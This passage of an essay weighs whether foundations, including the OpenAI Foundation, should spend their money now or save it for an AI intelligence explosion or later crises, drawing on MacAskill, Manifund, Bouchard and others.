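All dollar figures have to be adjusted for inflation, and *v* has to include all the later effects that early spending would have had. If a grant in 2027 trains ten lawyers who work for thirty years, the foundation should count all thirty years of their work.

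The rule can give the wrong answer if you average the chance of survival and the value of a later dollar separately. Suppose money will grow tenfold and two futures are equally likely. In a free society, the foundation has a 90% chance of surviving, but a later dollar does only 5% as much good as a dollar spent now because many other people can do the same work. Under a repressive government, a later dollar does 60% as much good, but the foundation has only a 10% chance of surviving. Multiplying the growth by the average chance of survival and the average value gives 10 × 0.5 × 0.325, or about 1.6, which suggests waiting. The correct method is to apply the rule to each future and then average the results. The free society gives 0.45 and the repressive one gives 0.6, so the average is about 0.53 and the foundation should spend now.

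The rule applies to the next dollar, not to the whole endowment. *v* falls as a foundation saves more, because its best later opportunities fill up, and rises as it spends more, because its current grants get worse. A sensible board would save up to the point where an extra dollar does equal good saved or spent, which will rarely mean saving nothing or everything.

### Saving for the intelligence explosion

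In 2026 the main argument about when to spend concerned the next few years. Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* is a conversation between MacAskill and his colleague Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI might develop. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean a period when AI systems do most AI research and rapidly improve one another. They believe the stock market has not fully priced in this prospect, so they think a donor who takes it seriously could plausibly multiply their money by 10 to 100 before or during the explosion.

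They also expect money to buy more during the explosion. Today, a charity that wants to grow quickly has to find, train and manage good staff. If AI systems could do the same work, the charity could expand almost as fast as it could buy computing power. A donor could direct huge numbers of AI systems to research defences against biological weapons, computer security, or neglected fields such as population ethics. Large institutions would be slow to notice that such work had become cheap, so donors who adapted faster would find bargains.

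This argument supports saving for the transition, but it does not directly support keeping money for after it. A fund that followed MacAskill's plan would spend most of its money during the explosion and might have little left afterwards. Many people who agree with him about waiting until 2030 could still reject an endowment meant to last until 2080.

He and Davidson also discuss an idea closer to an endowment. To prevent their own values from drifting, donors could irrevocably give their charitable money to independent foundations with binding constitutions. Such a foundation could hold a reserve for later, but only if the donors wrote that into its constitution.

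*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, an older paper, comes closer to valuing money after the transition for its own sake. It models which spending schedule does the most good with the capital left after artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. That capital is worth nothing if humanity goes extinct, so some money has to go to safety research beforehand. The best schedule in the model is to save everything while AGI is very unlikely within the decade, then spend about 3% a year once its expected date is within a few decades. Most people in the 2026 debate want faster spending, partly because many of them expect transformative AI much sooner.

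### The case for giving before 2030

In *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, Carol N (2026) replied to MacAskill on behalf of the funding platform Manifund. An early draft of MacAskill's argument suggested that a large donor might give away 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund thinks the figure should be more like 30 to 50%.

Five percent of the OpenAI Foundation's end-2025 holdings would be about $8 billion, and 30 to 50% would be $50 billion to $84 billion. If the Foundation spent $1 billion a year from 2026 to 2029, it would give away less than half of even MacAskill's amount.

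Manifund mainly argues that most future donors to AI causes already own AI shares, so if those shares grow tenfold, everyone's budget grows with them. In its example, a donor could give $1 billion this year and provide half of all the funding in the field. If the donor waited until the money became $10 billion, other donors might by then be giving $1 trillion a year, and the $10 billion would be only 1% of the total. If a donor's impact depends on their share of funding, waiting would cut it by a factor of fifty.

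In the waiting rule, *v* falls as *m* rises. If everyone's money grew tenfold, the value of each dollar would fall to about a tenth, even without any new donors. A foundation with a 70% chance of surviving with its purpose intact would then get 10 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.7. Because this is less than 1, the foundation should spend now.

This argument is strong for popular causes but weaker for counterweight work, which very few AI donors fund. If ten times as much money flows into medical research and almost none into lawsuits against AI companies, later dollars for lawsuits will face little competition from other donors. But those lawsuits will still face richer opponents, and a foundation that holds only AI shares cannot outgrow the companies it would oppose.

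Manifund also argues that new organisations need time as well as money, because they have to work out what to do, earn trust and learn from mistakes, and that donors need practice too. MacAskill partly agrees. He thinks the best grants today are often those that will help donors give more, and more effectively, at the crucial time. He also worries that his whole argument could fail if philanthropy depends on slow real-world learning that no amount of AI labour can speed up. They disagree partly about how many current grants count as preparation. Manifund thinks nearly any good grant does, because it creates an organisation that can grow later and gives funders results to learn from.

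The most important objection to a foundation saving its money to act as a counterweight later is that humans may have lost their influence by the time it spends the money. Manifund would rather pay for good decisions while people still have some power than hand hundreds of billions of dollars to AI systems and hope they solve the remaining problems. Mowshowitz takes a harsher view in a passage quoted under Carol N's essay, arguing that later money will do far less good because people will be dead, will have lost, or will be winning and have plenty of funding.

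An endowment would be most useful in a future where people are alive, the law still protects property, and power has become concentrated but some of it can still be contested. Mowshowitz's list leaves little room for that future. If he would count it as having already lost, he and the supporters of a reserve disagree about whether such a loss can be reversed. Past shifts of power have often taken decades to complete and decades more to undo, but advanced AI could make such shifts much faster or much harder to reverse.

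Carol N offers another explanation for the dispute. MacAskill thinks that some futures in which humanity survives are vastly better than others, so steering towards the best ones may be worth more than preventing extinction. If the chances to steer will be easier to see during the intelligence explosion, it makes sense to save for it. Someone who mainly fears extinction has much less reason to wait. But caring about the distant future doesn't settle when to spend. *Patient vs urgent longtermism has little direct bearing on giving now vs later* leans towards spending more now, both for people who think the crucial period is near and for those who think it is far away, though its author considers neither recommendation robust.

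The returns are also in doubt. A commenter on Manifund's essay pointed out that if anyone could be sure of huge gains from AI shares, more people would already have bought them. Manifund replied that AI investments may well beat the market, but that it expects philanthropic giving to grow much more. Either way, a plan based on tenfold growth is a bet. A 10% annual return would multiply a foundation's money only about 2.6 times in ten years, so waiting would do more good only if a later dollar did more than about 39% as much good as one today.

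There is much more agreement about small donors. MacAskill and Davidson think small donors have a much weaker case for waiting. *We need unhobbled donors* urges individuals and small grantmakers to give quickly, because the new AI money will arrive slowly and unevenly, and the largest funders will overlook some projects. In the conversation Asterisk published, Berger likewise said that donors with available cash should probably spend faster, since there may be fewer cost-effective funding gaps once the larger sums arrive.

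### Bouchard's objections

The other dispute concerns much longer delays. In *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, Bouchard (2025) imagines a donor with $10 billion for the world's poorest people. The donor could invest it at 7% for a century and then hand over $8.68 trillion. But if the donor handed over the $10 billion today, the recipients could invest it themselves and end up with the same sum. If they preferred to spend some of it on food and medicine, Bouchard thinks that would probably be better for them.

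Trammell replied that his argument is about this difference. People tend to value their own present more than their descendants' future, so a donor who cares about both should be more patient than the recipients would choose to be. The argument is coherent but paternalistic, because the donor overrules living people on behalf of people who do not exist yet.

Bouchard also argues that lives could become more expensive to save. At $5,500 a life, the upper end of GiveWell's estimate for its top charities, $10 billion could save about 1.8 million lives now. If the poorest countries become as rich as the United States is today, saving a life there might cost $7.5 million, and the $8.68 trillion would save only about 1.2 million. The money would grow 868-fold, but each dollar would do about 1/1,364 as much good, so the waiting rule gives 0.64 even if the fund is certain to survive.

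The result depends heavily on the forecast for poor countries. If saving a life cost less than about $4.8 million in 2126, waiting would save more lives, ignoring the risk of losing the fund. Trammell's argument implies only that some later time is probably better than now, until enough of the funding for a cause is patient. He says he is not claiming that a hundred years is the right delay.

The cost argument also has little bearing on counterweights. Malaria is a known problem with a known price, and people die from it while donors wait, whereas nobody can buy protection today against every abuse of power in 2080. But the argument about who holds the money does apply, because a donor could give an endowment to a legal group now and let the group invest it.

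Bouchard also raises a legal objection, citing the philosopher David Thorstad's observation that most Western democracies prohibit patient philanthropy. Courts have been suspicious of it. In the mid-twentieth century, Jonathan Holdeen, a New York lawyer, set up trusts meant to accumulate wealth for up to a thousand years. Pennsylvania's courts later stopped the accumulation and made the trustees pay out the income. Trammell recalls that one argument against the trusts was that they would take over the world. A foundation whose share of wealth grew as fast as he and Patel expect could provoke the same response long before it became that powerful.

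### Should the OpenAI Foundation spend faster?

In *$1 billion is not enough*, Davidmanheim (2026) argues that the OpenAI Foundation should spend tens of billions of dollars a year whatever happens to AI. If OpenAI keeps growing, the Foundation can afford it. If OpenAI builds AI that transforms the world, everyone will become richer and the Foundation's money will matter less, so it should plan to spend everything within about a decade. If AI turns out to be a bubble, the Foundation should sell its shares while the price is high.

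The argument has a gap in each of the three futures, although its conclusion looks robust because it holds in all of them. Michael Townsend replied that in the first future, grantees might prefer $10,000 in six years to $100 today. Davidmanheim answered that at that growth rate, giving away $20 billion a year would use up only about 13% of the eventual endowment, and that a foundation unable to spend $20 billion well now would struggle even more with trillions. This is a good reason to start building capacity now, but it does not show that today's grants would do more good than later ones.

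The transformation scenario assumes that a richer world has less need of a foundation. Reich similarly says in the Asterisk conversation that the case for spending now becomes much stronger if an age of abundance is only 10 or 20 years away. Foundations would probably be less needed to fight poverty in countries that share the gains. But if a few people owned nearly everything in a rich world, work to check their power would be no less useful.

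The bubble scenario is a reason to sell shares, but not by itself a reason to spend the proceeds. The Foundation could sell $50 billion of stock, buy a broad mix of other assets and keep the money for thirty years, without giving up its control of OpenAI.

Tobias Häberli defended a slower start to the OpenAI Foundation's giving on practical grounds. Coefficient Giving directed just over $4 billion between 2014 and mid-2025, and 2025 was the first year it directed more than $1 billion. He would like the Foundation to commit publicly to giving something like 5% of its assets a year by 2028. Davidmanheim thinks that is far too slow for a board that expects artificial general intelligence soon, and notes that the Foundation could give through experienced funders while it hires its own staff. GiveWell and GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor people, could both use much more money.

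Häberli's target would mean spending more than $8 billion a year, eight times the current plan, and would still preserve the endowment in most futures where AI does well. A board that rejected even this pace would need to explain fairly specifically what it was saving for, and the Foundation has not published such an explanation.

### Three uses of one fund

A donor who is torn between saving and spending can also give endowments to other institutions now. The money then leaves the donor's control at once but stays invested. To see how this compares with the alternatives, suppose a foundation has $10 billion and earns 7% a year after inflation for 25 years:

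| Use of the money | Spent over the 25 years | Left at the end | Who controls what is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold it and spend nothing | Nothing | $54 billion | One board |
| Spend it in equal amounts over five years | $12 billion | Nothing | Nobody |
| Endow 20 institutions, each with a 5% payout | $16 billion | $16 billion | 20 boards |

One foundation that kept the $10 billion and paid out 5% a year would end up with the same totals as the 20 institutions, but the two arrangements would differ in who makes the decisions and when.

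Endowing other institutions addresses some of the strongest points on both sides of the 2026 dispute. The money can still earn high returns, as MacAskill wants, if the institutions invest it well. The institutions can also start hiring, learning and earning trust in 2027, as Manifund wants. They also need to spend much less at first. A foundation that gives $10 billion in ordinary grants over five years has to find people who can spend about $2.4 billion a year, while 20 endowed institutions would together spend $500 million in their first year.

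Reich also suggested that AI donors build institutions such as libraries and universities, as Carnegie and Rockefeller did. He is surprised that recent donors show so little interest, since a university could absorb $100 million or $1 billion fairly quickly. Clara Collier, Asterisk's editor, replied that student numbers are falling and that small experimental colleges are already struggling. Similarly, a legal centre needs cases that courts will hear and a newsroom needs readers who trust it, and an endowment can't guarantee either.

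This option reduces the donor's flexibility. A donor who endows 20 institutions in 2027 has to guess which ones the world will need in 2050. A donor who did this in 2000 might have endowed several groups to study telephone regulation and none to study AI. The donor also gives up the chance to move all the money to one urgent cause. And at a 5% payout, the endowments would shrink relative to private fortunes whose owners consumed less than 5%.

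Holding money in reserve makes the most sense for needs that nobody can describe yet. Bouchard objects that emergencies don't require a special foundation, since donors can keep their own savings and active foundations can change their plans. That usually works, but it works less well when a government frightens most foundations at the same time, because a fund that has promised its money to hospitals and scholarships cannot easily redirect it to court cases.

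Spending sooner is best for opportunities that will disappear. American states are already deciding whether AI systems can be legal persons, and a group that opens in 2035 will be too late to influence those decisions. The same is true of rules on who controls the first very capable AI systems, if Manifund is right that people have more influence now than they will later.

A large foundation could do all three. If a foundation with $10 billion spent 40% by 2030, used another 40% to endow other institutions and invested the remaining $2 billion at a 7% return, that reserve would grow to almost $11 billion in 25 years, slightly more than the foundation started with.

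But someone has to decide when to use the reserve, and patient donors can always find a reason to wait. In 2020, Trammell thought even the COVID-19 pandemic was probably not a time for them to spend more, because most of the damage would be over within a few years and governments were willing to pay. He may have been right, but a board that applied the same test every year could go decades without finding a crisis that qualified. A donor can guard against this by naming conditions for spending in advance, such as a government closing independent newspapers or ignoring court orders, and by setting a date after which the board must start spending the reserve even if none has been met.
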